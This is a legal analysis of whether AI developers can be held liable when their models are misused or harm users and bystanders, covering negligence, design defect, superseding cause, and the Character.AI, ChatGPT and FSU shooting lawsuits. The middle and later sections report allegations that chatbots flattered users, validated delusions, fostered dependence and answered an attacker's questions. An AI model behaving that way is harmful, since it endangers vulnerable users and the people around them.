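# Product liability for misused AI models, and what an IPO prospectus can say about its cost

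## Who can be liable when someone misuses a product

Product liability law lets people harmed by a product recover money from the businesses that made or sold it. Each U.S. state has its own version, and judges created most of it as part of tort law, the law of civil wrongs. In the last few years, plaintiffs have begun to bring these claims against companies that run general-purpose AI models, sometimes over harm that a user did to someone else. Whether the company has to pay depends largely on rules that courts developed for trucks, guns and phone apps.

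In a hypothetical case, a developer trains an AI model and runs it on its own servers. Customers send questions to this hosted model and get answers back, but never hold a copy of it. A small software firm, the developer's business customer, pays for access and builds an app that answers questions about car repair. One user of the app, who has a grudge against a man across town, asks how to make the brakes on a certain car fail partway through a drive without setting off the dashboard warning, and the app tells him. The man across town crashes and breaks his back. He is a bystander, meaning that he was not using the model and never agreed to its terms.

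The user is plainly liable, but he may be in prison and have no money, so the injured man's lawyer will also consider suing the software firm and the AI model's developer.

### What the injured man has to prove

Negligence is harming someone by failing to take the care that the law requires towards them. According to a guide to AI negligence in Lawfare, a legal publication, lawyers usually split the claim into duty, breach, causation (factual and "proximate") and injury, and the plaintiff must show that each is more likely true than not.

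Duty means that the developer owed this man some care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a general duty that a company owes to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk of physical harm or property damage. If the user had emptied the man's bank account instead of injuring his spine, the claim would be weaker, because courts recognise a duty to avoid purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances.

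To decide whether a developer breached its duty of care, a court compares what the developer did with what a reasonable developer would have done. For example, it may consider whether the developer tested the model for the sort of request at issue and installed the safeguards its competitors use. Falling short of industry practice counts heavily against a defendant, but following it does not guarantee that the defendant will avoid liability.

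Causation has two parts. The first, factual cause, requires that the developer's carelessness contributed to the crash. California courts ask whether it was a "substantial factor", a test that Ayanian, in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, expects to decide many of the current chatbot suits. If the same instructions are in a repair manual at the public library, the developer will argue that its model made no difference. The man may also never find out that the saboteur used AI. The second part, proximate cause, requires the link between carelessness and injury to be close enough to make liability fair. Here the developer's main defence is the user's crime.

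Under strict product liability, a plaintiff must prove that a product was defective, but not that the defendant was careless. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1201. Strict Liability* (2025), one of the state's standard jury instructions, covers manufacturing defects, where one unit or batch comes out wrong. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant made, distributed or sold the product, that it was defective, that the plaintiff was harmed, and that the defect was a substantial factor in the harm. Our injured man would make a similar case but allege a design defect, which affects the whole product line, because every customer who asked the brake question would have been talking to the same model. Whether a hosted model is a "product" at all is an open question, which the ChatGPT cases raise directly. A negligence claim does not depend on the answer. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law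 at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, calls negligence the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law.

California has two tests for a design defect. Under the first, the consumer expectations test, jurors decide whether the product performed as safely as an ordinary consumer would have expected when "used or misused in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way", in the words of the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025). This test is hard to apply to deliberate misuse, because the saboteur in our example is the consumer, and the app did exactly what he wanted. A bystander's lawyer would have to persuade the jury that ordinary people expect a repair app to refuse to answer such a question.

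The second test weighs the risks of a design against its benefits. Jurors consider how grave and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and how much less useful it would have made the product. In California, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the burden of proof shifts to the maker to justify the design. In our case the proposed alternative might be a filter that refuses questions about how to disable brakes undetected. The developer would answer that mechanics, teachers and crash investigators ask similar questions, and that a filter strict enough to stop the saboteur would refuse them too. A plaintiff can plead both tests, but as alternatives. According to CLM's *California Product Liability Resources*, a maker cannot defend itself under the consumer expectations test by showing that the design's benefits outweigh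 its risks.

Negligence and strict liability claims can be more alike than their names suggest. In Georgia, judges weigh a design's risks against its usefulness in the same way under either claim.

### When the user's crime excuses the maker

A maker does not escape liability just because a product was used in a way it wasn't intended to be. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering*, a 1978 case about a loader, the Supreme Court of California reversed a verdict for the defendants because the trial judge had told jurors to ask whether the machine was unreasonably dangerous "for its intended use". Designers must also take into account misuse they can foresee, such as people standing on chairs or driving too fast.

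Deliberate wrongdoing by somebody else is a harder case. The closest precedent for our injured man comes from Georgia. According to the complaint, Christal McGee was driving at 107 miles per hour in September 2015 when she hit the back of Wentworth Maynard's car. She was using Snapchat's Speed Filter, which put the user's real speed on a photo. Maynard and his wife sued McGee and Snap, the app's maker. A trial judge dismissed the claim against Snap. An appeals court agreed, holding that a maker's duty of safe design does not extend to people hurt by a third party's intentional and wrongful misuse.

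In *Maynard et al. v. Snapchat, Inc.* (2022), Justice Colvin, writing for the Georgia Supreme Court, rejected a blanket exception for intentional misuse. The test is whether the maker could reasonably foresee the particular risk. The Maynards alleged that Snap knew drivers were making a game of reaching 100 miles per hour, knew of at least one earlier crash, and showed users a warning that read "Please, DO NOT Snap and drive." Snap cited the warning in its defence, but the warning also suggested that Snap had thought of the danger.

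The court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, a request to end a case early because the facts alleged, even if true, would not make the defendant liable. It therefore assumed the Maynards' account was true and did not decide whether Snap had been careless. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, still lists the case as apparently ongoing.

Snap's best authority was *Modisette v. Apple*, a 2018 California decision about a driver who caused a crash while using FaceTime, Apple's video-call app. The court threw out the claims against Apple because nothing Apple did had induced the driver's recklessness, and the phone had only created the condition that made the injuries possible. Colvin thought Georgia and California law were closer than they looked, since Georgia courts could reach the same result through proximate cause. The brake case falls somewhere between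 Snap's case and Apple's. Snap allegedly encouraged speeding, whereas the developer did not encourage sabotage. But a model that works out how to defeat a particular car's brakes contributes far more to the crime than a phone contributes to a distracted driver's crash.

A developer that breached a duty can still argue that the user's act was a superseding cause, which is a later act, often a crime, that courts treat as breaking the link between a defendant's conduct and the harm. Under Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025), the defendant must prove that the criminal act came after its own conduct, and that it did not know and could not reasonably have foreseen that someone would be likely to exploit the situation to commit this type of act. The court decisions collected under the instruction differ on how readily a crime supersedes earlier negligence.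 In a 1993 decision, the court wrote that it ordinarily will. In a 1979 decision, another court said the old rule that it automatically does had lost its "dogmatic rigidity", but the court still required "a particular and foreseeable hazard" to a foreseeable class of people.

One principle in those notes helps bystanders a good deal. Under the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, a crime does not cut off liability if its likelihood is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A developer sued for having no safeguard against sabotage requests would therefore struggle to argue that sabotage was unforeseeable. Several developers also weakened that argument by publicly pledging in 2023 to test their models for misuse. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect such acknowledgements to support a finding that serious misuse is foreseeable.

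The defence may work differently under strict liability. In *Collins v. Navistar* (2013), someone threw a piece of concrete at a truck, killing the driver, whose family blamed the windshield. The California appeals court held that the trial judge should not have given the superseding-crime instruction, since the thrower had not chosen the truck for a defect in its windshield. Our saboteur took advantage of what the developer had built, so the developer would have a better claim to the instruction than the truck maker had.

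A *jailbreak* is a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) predicts developers will say that a jailbreak breaks the chain of causation. The paper would accept that defence only for sophisticated attacks, on the grounds that a company should not profit from weak safeguards. *Operational Agency* (2026) similarly argues that a malicious prompt can be a superseding cause, but that a developer who carelessly built an easily exploited tool may still bear part of the liability. These are scholars' proposals and do not bind courts. But they replace a vague question about fairness with the question of how much effort the attack took, which experts can testify on.

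Companies are also not always liable for misuse they could have foreseen. Some courts have shielded gun makers from liability for foreseeable shootings because they thought such suits socially undesirable, and judges have held that car dealers need not check whether a buyer has a driving licence. A court could make a similar policy ruling for AI models, and different states may well rule differently. The American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements, approved a project called *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* in October 2024, and its advisers were scheduled to meet about a draft in June 2026.

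### Other claims, and who ends up paying

Plaintiffs rarely rely on one theory. Three others come up in suits over misuse:

- Aiding and abetting requires a wrong by somebody else, the defendant's knowledge of that wrong, and substantial assistance in committing it, as Rinkerman (2026), in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*, summarises the test. Knowledge is the hard part when software answered the user and no employee read the exchange.
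- Negligent entrustment means carelessly handing a dangerous thing to someone unfit to have it, such as a car to a drunk friend. Applied to a hosted model, the "thing" is the account that the company could have suspended.
- Public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole public shares, such as health or safety. States and cities bring most of these claims, often to recover what the problem has cost them.

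A negligent defendant in California cannot avoid responsibility just because another person was also a substantial factor in causing the harm, according to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation*. When several defendants are jointly liable, the plaintiff may collect the whole award from any one of them, who can then try to recover shares from the others. States limit joint liability in various ways. California keeps it for economic losses such as medical bills but generally divides damages for pain and suffering by share of fault. If a developer is rich and the criminal who misused its model has no money, joint liability can affect how much the developer pays more than the jury's percentages of fault do.

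Indemnity is a right to make someone else cover a loss. A developer's contract might require the software firm to reimburse the developer for claims arising from the repair app. This would shift the cost to the software firm without affecting the bystander's right to sue either company, but the developer could recover only as much as the small firm can pay.

Terms of service are similarly limited because they bind only the people who agree to them. The user agreed to rules against harming people, so the developer can ban him, sue him for breach, or hold him to a clause that caps damages. The man with the broken back never agreed to the terms, so they don't bind him. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains that tort claims, unlike contract claims, don't require a relationship between the parties. The terms can still serve as evidence. Snap persuaded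 its trial judge that McGee's breach of the terms, together with her disregard of the warning, had broken the causal chain. But a rule against a specific misuse also shows that the company foresaw it, and an unenforced rule is weak evidence that the company took care to prevent it.

### What hosting changes

A company that sells hammers doesn't learn what its customers do with them, and it can't disable a hammer that a burglar is using.

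A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is in much the same position once people have downloaded them. It cannot watch what they do or take the copies back, and someone with modest technical skill can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Publishing the weights may itself be negligent if the danger was foreseeable, but the developer could only have protected our injured man before release.

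The developer of a hosted model can act against misuse for as long as the service runs. According to Ramakrishnan, it can scan for suspicious questions and patterns of use, require proof of age or profession before unlocking some abilities, watch for jailbreaks, and revoke access, including a business customer's. In the brake case, the model could have refused to answer. If it did refuse and the user then rephrased the question six times, the developer could have noticed the pattern. The developer could also have told the software firm, which may be the only party that knows the user's name. It could have changed the model the day after a first incident, much as Snap could keep revising its app after learning how drivers used the Speed Filter. A plaintiff can argue that a reasonable company would have taken each of these steps. Whether the company also had a duty to warn the police or the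 victim is a separate question, and the outcome of the Tumbler Ridge case depends on it.

A developer is not automatically liable whenever someone misuses its model. Safeguards are imperfect, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported in December 2025 that it had found weaknesses in every system it tested. But the jury in a negligence case decides whether the developer's precautions were reasonable, and it can find that good safeguards were reasonable even if they failed once.

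### The general-purpose-tool objection

Many technologists reject the premise of this argument. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who runs the company Answer.AI, argued against it in a submission on SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models that the governor later vetoed. In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, Howard (2024) argued that a model is general-purpose software, "much like a word processor, calculator, or web browser". He said its creator can no more ensure that nobody uses it for harm than the maker of a browser can. If creators are liable anyway, he warned, only big companies with well-funded legal teams will be able to make such tools. He wanted the law to regulate risky uses, in fields such as health care and criminal justice, rather than development.

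Goldman raises a related concern in *Snapchat May Have a Duty Not to Design Dangerous Software*, that the Georgia ruling could create legal risk for every internet service whose tools criminals will inevitably misuse.

Much of this is right, and some defenders of liability concede it. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice breaks into a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. He finds it implausible to make the developer pay for that without proof of fault, and he expects virtually all courts to refuse. A general-purpose model has too many possible misuses to foresee or insure against one by one. A developer also captures only part of the benefit its model creates, so making it pay for all of the harm would push useful abilities off the market. Ramakrishnan still calls it indefensible to hold that developers should owe nothing for misuse.

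Howard's comparison fits downloadable weights much better than hosted models, because the developer of a hosted model has more knowledge of its use and more control over it. The maker of a word processor cannot see a ransom note being typed on someone's own computer. A hosted model receives the request and composes the answer on machines that the developer can use to stop it. Downloadable weights were Howard's main concern, since his submission is largely a defence of open-source development. Two months later, in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, Howard (2024) distinguished between releasing a model's weights and deploying a system, and recommended that legislators regulate systems and not models. A hosted chatbot is a deployed system, so by that distinction it is a fair target for regulation, even if he did not have tort suits in mind.

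The objection is still right that a conversation may not reveal a user's intent, since a mechanic and a saboteur could ask the same question about brake lines. The bystander's case is weak if the user asked one ordinary question, and much stronger if he named his victim, or if the company had already flagged his account and left it open. This gives developers an incentive to look less closely, because they will then have less in their files for a plaintiff to find. Ramakrishnan lists this among the serious drawbacks of tort law, noting that fear of liability can discourage developers from investigating the risks of their own models. Negligence law partly addresses the problem by letting a plaintiff rely on what the developer should have known as well as on what it knew. But proving what a developer should have known is harder and more expensive than producing an internal warning that somebody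 ignored.

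## The ChatGPT suicide and murder cases: is a chatbot a product?

Strict product liability applies only to products, and a hosted chatbot doesn't look much like one, because the user receives words on a screen rather than a physical object. If a court decides that the chatbot is a service, or that the plaintiff's complaint is about ideas, the plaintiff can't rely on strict liability and has to prove negligence. Most plaintiffs in these cases are users or their families, but the courts' answer on whether a chatbot is a product will largely apply to bystanders too.

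### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app where users talk with chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities and other roles. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, downloaded it in April 2023. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted within a couple of months. He talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, sometimes sexually, and wrote in a journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one of them. His parents took him to a therapist, who didn't know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024 they confiscated his phone. Five days later he found it, exchanged a few last messages with that character about coming home to her, and took his own life.

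Garcia sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google, where the founders had worked on an earlier chatbot model. The defendants moved to dismiss, but in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let nearly all of the case go ahead. Like the Georgia judges in Snap's case, she had to assume Garcia's account was true, so she made no findings about what the app did to Sewell.

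Florida follows an older Restatement that gives examples of products, such as a car, a water heater and a chair, but never defines the term. Conway therefore looked at how other courts had treated intangible things. They generally refuse to treat ideas, words or information as products. In one case a mother blamed a video game for inspiring a player to stab her son, and the court held that the game was not a product because the alleged harm came from its expressive ideas. But courts also distinguish ideas from the item that contains them. In *Brookes v. Lyft*, a 2022 decision by a Florida trial court, someone hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the company's app had distracted the driver. The court treated the app as a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app, not from an idea in it.

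Garcia objected to both the app's content and its design. Her content allegations concerned what the characters told her son about sex and suicide. Her design allegations were that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or block indecent material, and had its characters imitate human habits such as stuttering and showing "typing" dots. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". She held that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from those defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

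The qualifier "so far as" is important. Conway did not go through the allegations one by one to separate design from content, and Garcia did not have to remove the content from her complaint. Someone would have had to separate the two before a verdict.

The defendants' other main argument was that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's output as speech. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech at all. The defendants had compared the chatbot with video-game characters and social media posts without explaining why the words a language model strings together express anything. Conway drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett of the US Supreme Court wondered whether a company makes an expressive choice when it hands a decision to an AI tool. Another developer could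 still win this point with a better argument or more evidence.

Conway's ruling on duty may help bystanders more than her product ruling. Garcia could not show that the defendants had the kind of custody over Sewell that makes a hospital responsible for preventing a patient's suicide. But Florida also imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk of harming others and who can control that risk. Conway found that Garcia had alleged enough to meet that standard, which does not require the injured person to be a customer.

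Conway also let claims proceed against Google as the alleged maker of a component and for aiding and abetting. Garcia alleged that Google's own researchers had warned about the underlying technology, which could show actual knowledge, and that Google had supplied computing services suited to the startup's needs. Conway contrasted those services with the ones Twitter offers to everyone. An investor or cloud provider with close ties to a developer therefore can't count on early dismissal from a suit.

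The case ended before anyone tested these rulings. In July 2025, Conway refused to allow an early appeal. ABC 17 News reported that a filing of January 7, 2026 disclosed a settlement with all the remaining defendants, who also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not immediately available. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. So the best-known ruling that a chatbot can be a product comes from one trial judge applying Florida law to untested allegations. California judges may find it persuasive but don't have to follow it. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that early wins of this kind may give plaintiffs false hope, but also thought plaintiffs' lawyers might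 "overrun and extinguish the AI industry".

### Raine and the coordinated California cases

Matthew and Maria Raine filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They sued several OpenAI companies and the chief executive, Sam Altman. They pleaded design defect and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence, as a hedge in case a judge decides that ChatGPT is not a product. They also brought a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, a wrongful death claim for their own loss, and a survival action, a claim that Adam could have brought himself had he lived.

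Their suit also points to a safer design. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI already had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If so, the company will struggle to argue that it could not block a conversation. It could still reply that recognising a request for song lyrics is easier than telling a suicidal teenager from a novelist or a worried friend.

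OpenAI's answer, filed in November 2025, concentrated on causation, a defence that doesn't depend on whether ChatGPT is a product. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reported that the company called the death a tragedy but said the full chat history showed it "was not caused by ChatGPT". OpenAI said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it.

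More suits followed, and in November 2025 lawyers from the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, which had both represented Garcia, asked the California courts to put eight cases before a single judge. Five concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to the lawyers' summary in *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Surviving users brought the other three. In every case, the lawyers alleged that ChatGPT had made users psychologically dependent by remembering intimate details, imitating human empathy, flattering users and agreeing with them, pressing them to keep talking, and being available at any hour.

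On February 3, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court granted the request for coordination in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). By then the group had grown to twelve suits, which now share the number JCCP 5431, for Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding. OpenAI supported coordination. The Raines opposed it, as did the bank suing on behalf of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her. Murphy also paused all twelve suits, including the Raines' suit, which was the oldest, until a coordination judge took over. During the pause, he barred further proceedings on whether the complaints were legally sufficient.

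Judge Ethan Schulman has since taken over. In July 2026 plaintiffs' lawyers told him to expect many more suits, and Swift (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the litigation could last for years. On August 4 Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs, who were by then also suing Microsoft, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). That order is procedural, and the coordinated cases do not appear to have a trial date yet. On December 1, Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 coordinated suits and still described whether ChatGPT is a product or a service as a central legal question.

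### Product, service or expression

OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings in the coordinated cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Some California authority supports this position. In *Jacobs v. Meta* (2023), a trial judge found Facebook more like a service than a product because it is a platform that connects its users.

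That reasoning fits ChatGPT less well, because ChatGPT writes the replies itself instead of passing on messages from other people. The judge in *Jacobs* also did not consider whether Facebook's recommendation algorithms might be products on their own. Later in 2023, a federal judge in California handling a large group of suits over teenagers' social media use declined to decide whether whole platforms were products. She instead asked whether each challenged feature was closer to a physical object or to ideas and expression. The ChatGPT plaintiffs have drafted their complaints for this approach by listing specific features. Two state court verdicts against social media companies over harm to minors, in New Mexico and California in March 2026, also give them some encouragement. Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) describes both verdicts as background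 to the federal cases.

The plaintiffs will probably find it harder to overcome the objection that a chatbot's output is expression than the objection that ChatGPT is a service. Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian with bipolar disorder, survived a suicide attempt in March 2025. In *Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, a Tech Justice Law case, he alleges that GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, encouraged his belief that he was Jesus Christ. He says that when he worried he was in a "crazy delusion", it told him that doubt was part of the journey. His lawyers quote dozens of such sentences and attribute them to the model's design. They say that OpenAI tuned it to mirror a user's mood, and that it ended its replies with questions to keep him talking.

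Lines needs the quotations to show most of his injury, and he needs the design allegations so that he isn't suing only over words. A judge who follows Garcia can allow such a complaint because it contains both. A sceptic will say that the distinction between design and words doesn't exclude any claims, because a good lawyer can redescribe any harmful sentence as a defect in the machine that wrote it.

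The plaintiffs' best reply is that some changes would have made the chatbot safer whatever the conversation was about. A judge could fault the lack of an age check, or a default personality that calls itself the user's friend, without disapproving of any idea. Faulting the lack of a filter on a particular subject comes closer to disapproving of an idea. The bystander in the brake case therefore has a weaker product claim than Garcia had. The repair app gave the saboteur accurate information, which courts generally refuse to call a product, and did not manipulate him or pretend to love him. The bystander would have to argue that the defect was the missing filter or the lack of any system for noticing repeated attempts. The second is easier to describe as a design defect, but he may well do better with a negligence claim.

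Proposing a safer design is also technically difficult, because no single line of code makes a language model produce a given sentence. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in 2025 that developers cannot say precisely why a model produces the words it does. Plaintiffs seem able to work around this, because an expert can test a safer design without explaining the mechanism. The expert can run the same conversations through a modified model, or one with an extra filter, and count how often the harmful answer comes back. The opacity may also weaken a free speech defence, since a message is harder to call the company's expression if nobody at the company chose it. A defence based on the user's right to receive information may survive that objection.

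John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University quoted by JURIST, objects that liability without fault could discourage useful AI even if a chatbot counts as a product. He argues that courts cannot know enough to weigh the full consequences.

### The killing of Suzanne Adams

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former tech worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. His estate alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions by telling him that he had computer chips in his brain, that people he knew were trying to assassinate him, and that his mother was spying on him and had tried to kill him.

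Of the people in these cases, Adams matters most to the question of misuse because she was a bystander. When a user dies, OpenAI can point to the user's medical history and the warnings he ignored, as it did with Adam Raine. It can't say that Adams ignored ChatGPT's warnings or agreed to its terms. Strict liability also wouldn't necessarily exclude her just because she wasn't the user. Florida extended it to foreseeable bystanders in 1976, in *West v. Caterpillar*, after every other state that had faced the question had done the same.

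However, OpenAI can argue that Soelberg's crime was a superseding cause, which would break the legal link between the chatbot and her death. Her estate will probably need to show that violence against someone other than the user was foreseeable, and evidence about suicidal users may not be enough. The older cases on expression also weigh against the estate. The mother who sued over the video game did so because a player had stabbed her son. In *James v. Meow Media*, a 2002 case about a young man who killed several people, a federal appeals court refused to treat the ideas in games, films and internet material as products. The people harmed in those cases were bystanders too. The estate can answer that a game presents much the same story to every player, whereas ChatGPT allegedly built a story around Soelberg that included his mother.

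The alleged facts also differ from the brake case because the estates claim that ChatGPT gave Soelberg a motive rather than a method. They say the flattery that harmed him was part of ChatGPT's design, not the result of a calculating criminal tricking it. If Adams's estate wins, bystanders will have a strong precedent for cases where a chatbot worsened a user's delusions. The precedent would be weaker against a developer whose model gave instructions to someone who had already decided to do harm.

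The victim's estate and the killer's estate have both sued OpenAI over these deaths, and the suits concern many of the same conversations. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI and Altman in state court in San Francisco in December 2025. In a passage quoted by Courthouse News, the bank alleges that ChatGPT "eagerly accepted every seed" of Soelberg's delusional thinking. Its suit is one of the twelve that Murphy coordinated and is now before Schulman. About three weeks after the bank sued, Emily Lyons, who represents Soelberg's estate, sued in federal court in San Francisco. She alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to flatter and validate its users, and claims failure to warn, negligence and unfair competition.

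In March 2026 OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause Lyons's suit. It relied on the *Colorado River* doctrine, under which a federal court may step aside when a similar case is pending in state court. Seeborg refused on April 13. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that he doubted the state case would resolve the federal one. He wrote that two questions were "not necessarily coextensive": whether the model encouraged delusions and violence towards others in a way that caused Adams's death, and whether it encouraged delusions and self-harm in a way that caused Soelberg's.

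Seeborg decided only that the federal suit could proceed alongside the state one. He did not rule that ChatGPT is a product, that it is defective, or that it caused either death, and OpenAI can still contest all three. But his reason for keeping the suits apart is relevant to what a safe design would have to do. A chatbot that reliably refers suicidal users to a crisis line may still fail to protect a paranoid user's mother. A jury could find OpenAI's precautions adequate for Soelberg and inadequate for Adams, or the reverse.

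In April 2026 another non-user sued OpenAI anonymously, alleging that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her while it fuelled his delusions about her. He had recently left a mental health facility, and she asked for protection because she feared that he would go back to the chatbot to plan threats. OpenAI had already suspended his account. According to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep the account locked until a hearing on May 6.

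## The Florida State University shooting: information given to an attacker

The suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University (FSU) mainly allege that ChatGPT gave useful facts to a man who was planning an attack. That makes them closer to the brake case than to the Adams case, in which Suzanne Adams's estate says that ChatGPT gave her son a reason to kill her. OpenAI says the facts in the FSU case were public, which gives it two defences that it lacks in the Adams case. It can argue that the law protects the sharing of true information, and that the attacker would have found the same information without ChatGPT.

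On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two men on the Tallahassee campus and wounded five or six other people, depending on the account. Police say the gunman was Phoenix Ikner, then a 20-year-old student. He has pleaded not guilty, and Particle News reported an October 2026 trial date. One of the dead, Tiru Chabba, was a bystander, like Adams. He worked for a food-service company and was on campus for his job.

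### What Chabba's widow alleges

Vandana Joshi, Chabba's widow, sued eleven OpenAI entities and Ikner in federal court in Tallahassee in May 2026. Her *Complaint* (2026) draws on chat logs that Florida police obtained. She says Ikner had hundreds of conversations with ChatGPT over several months. Many were about homework, exercise and dating. In others he described loneliness, bullying and depression, and ChatGPT advised him to see a therapist. She says he asked repeatedly about suicide, but ChatGPT gave its standard hotline message only twice.

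He also discussed political violence and earlier school shootings, including one at FSU in 2014. He asked about firearms, the campus, and how the news media cover shootings, and he uploaded photos of guns for ChatGPT to identify. On the day of the attack, according to Joshi, he asked how the country would react to a shooting at FSU and what would happen to the shooter.

Joshi says the conversations taken together would have alarmed "any thinking human", and that ChatGPT either failed to "connect the dots" or was never designed to. She proposes a safer design that would infer a user's intent from more than keywords, refuse dangerous requests and send high-risk conversations to a human reviewer. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) lists her claims as negligence, battery, defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death.

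She also alleges that ChatGPT flattered Ikner, fed his delusions and emboldened him, much as Adams's estate alleges it did with Soelberg. Her support for this looks thinner than the estate's, because the answers she quotes at length are factual replies to factual questions. None resembles the alleged warnings to Soelberg that his mother was spying on him.

Reese Gourley, who survived the shooting, filed a second federal suit in August 2026, against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliates, according to Sutton's *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (2026).

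### OpenAI's motion to dismiss

In September 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss Joshi's suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also argued that the First Amendment protects the information ChatGPT supplied. Joshi replied in October that free speech cannot shield the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion.

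The argument about knowledge has some force. Reason's writer thinks ChatGPT gave "neutral information" in reply to questions that did not obviously come from a would-be murderer. Many of the questions, taken individually, could have come from a hunter, a criminology student or a nervous parent. A pattern in them is easier to see after the attack than before it. Suppose a service has 100 million users, ten of whom are planning an attack, and an automated filter catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users. It would flag nine attackers and about 10,000 innocent people.

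Those numbers are invented, but the harm from false alarms seems to depend heavily on what OpenAI was supposed to do with a flagged conversation. Reporting 10,000 innocent people to the police would do serious harm. Paying staff to read 10,000 conversations would be a modest expense for a company of OpenAI's size, though its users might object to the loss of privacy. In the complaint, Joshi asks for at least this kind of staff review.

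### The speech defence and older cases on dangerous publications

Joshi makes two complaints about ChatGPT's design, that it answered the attacker and that nobody reviewed the conversations, and OpenAI needs a different defence to each. The First Amendment matters a great deal to the first complaint, because a court would be penalising the company for communicating facts. It matters much less to the second, because a human can review a chat without suppressing any of it. For that complaint, though, Joshi has to show that OpenAI owed strangers a duty to review conversations and act on what it found. Her case would be stronger if employees had already seen the attacker's account, as the plaintiffs allege happened in the Tumbler Ridge case.

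American law has no general exception to free speech protection for dangerous information. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the US Supreme Court held that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. The answers Joshi quotes don't advocate anything, so she is unlikely to win by calling them incitement.

OpenAI's most useful precedent may be *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, which a federal appeals court in California decided in 1991. Two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to choose wild mushrooms to eat, and both needed liver transplants. The court held that strict product liability doesn't extend to the ideas in a book, and that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts. If a publisher isn't liable when false information leads its own readers to eat poisonous mushrooms, liability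 for accurate information seems even harder to establish.

A plaintiff could distinguish *Winter* on three grounds. Putnam neither wrote nor edited the book, whereas OpenAI's model composed every answer Ikner received. The *Winter* court also set apart cases that treated aviation charts as products, because a pilot uses a chart as a tool, like a compass. It suggested that software that fails to do its job might be a product too. Finally, unlike the mushroom hunters, who chose to trust the book, Chabba had no choice in the matter.

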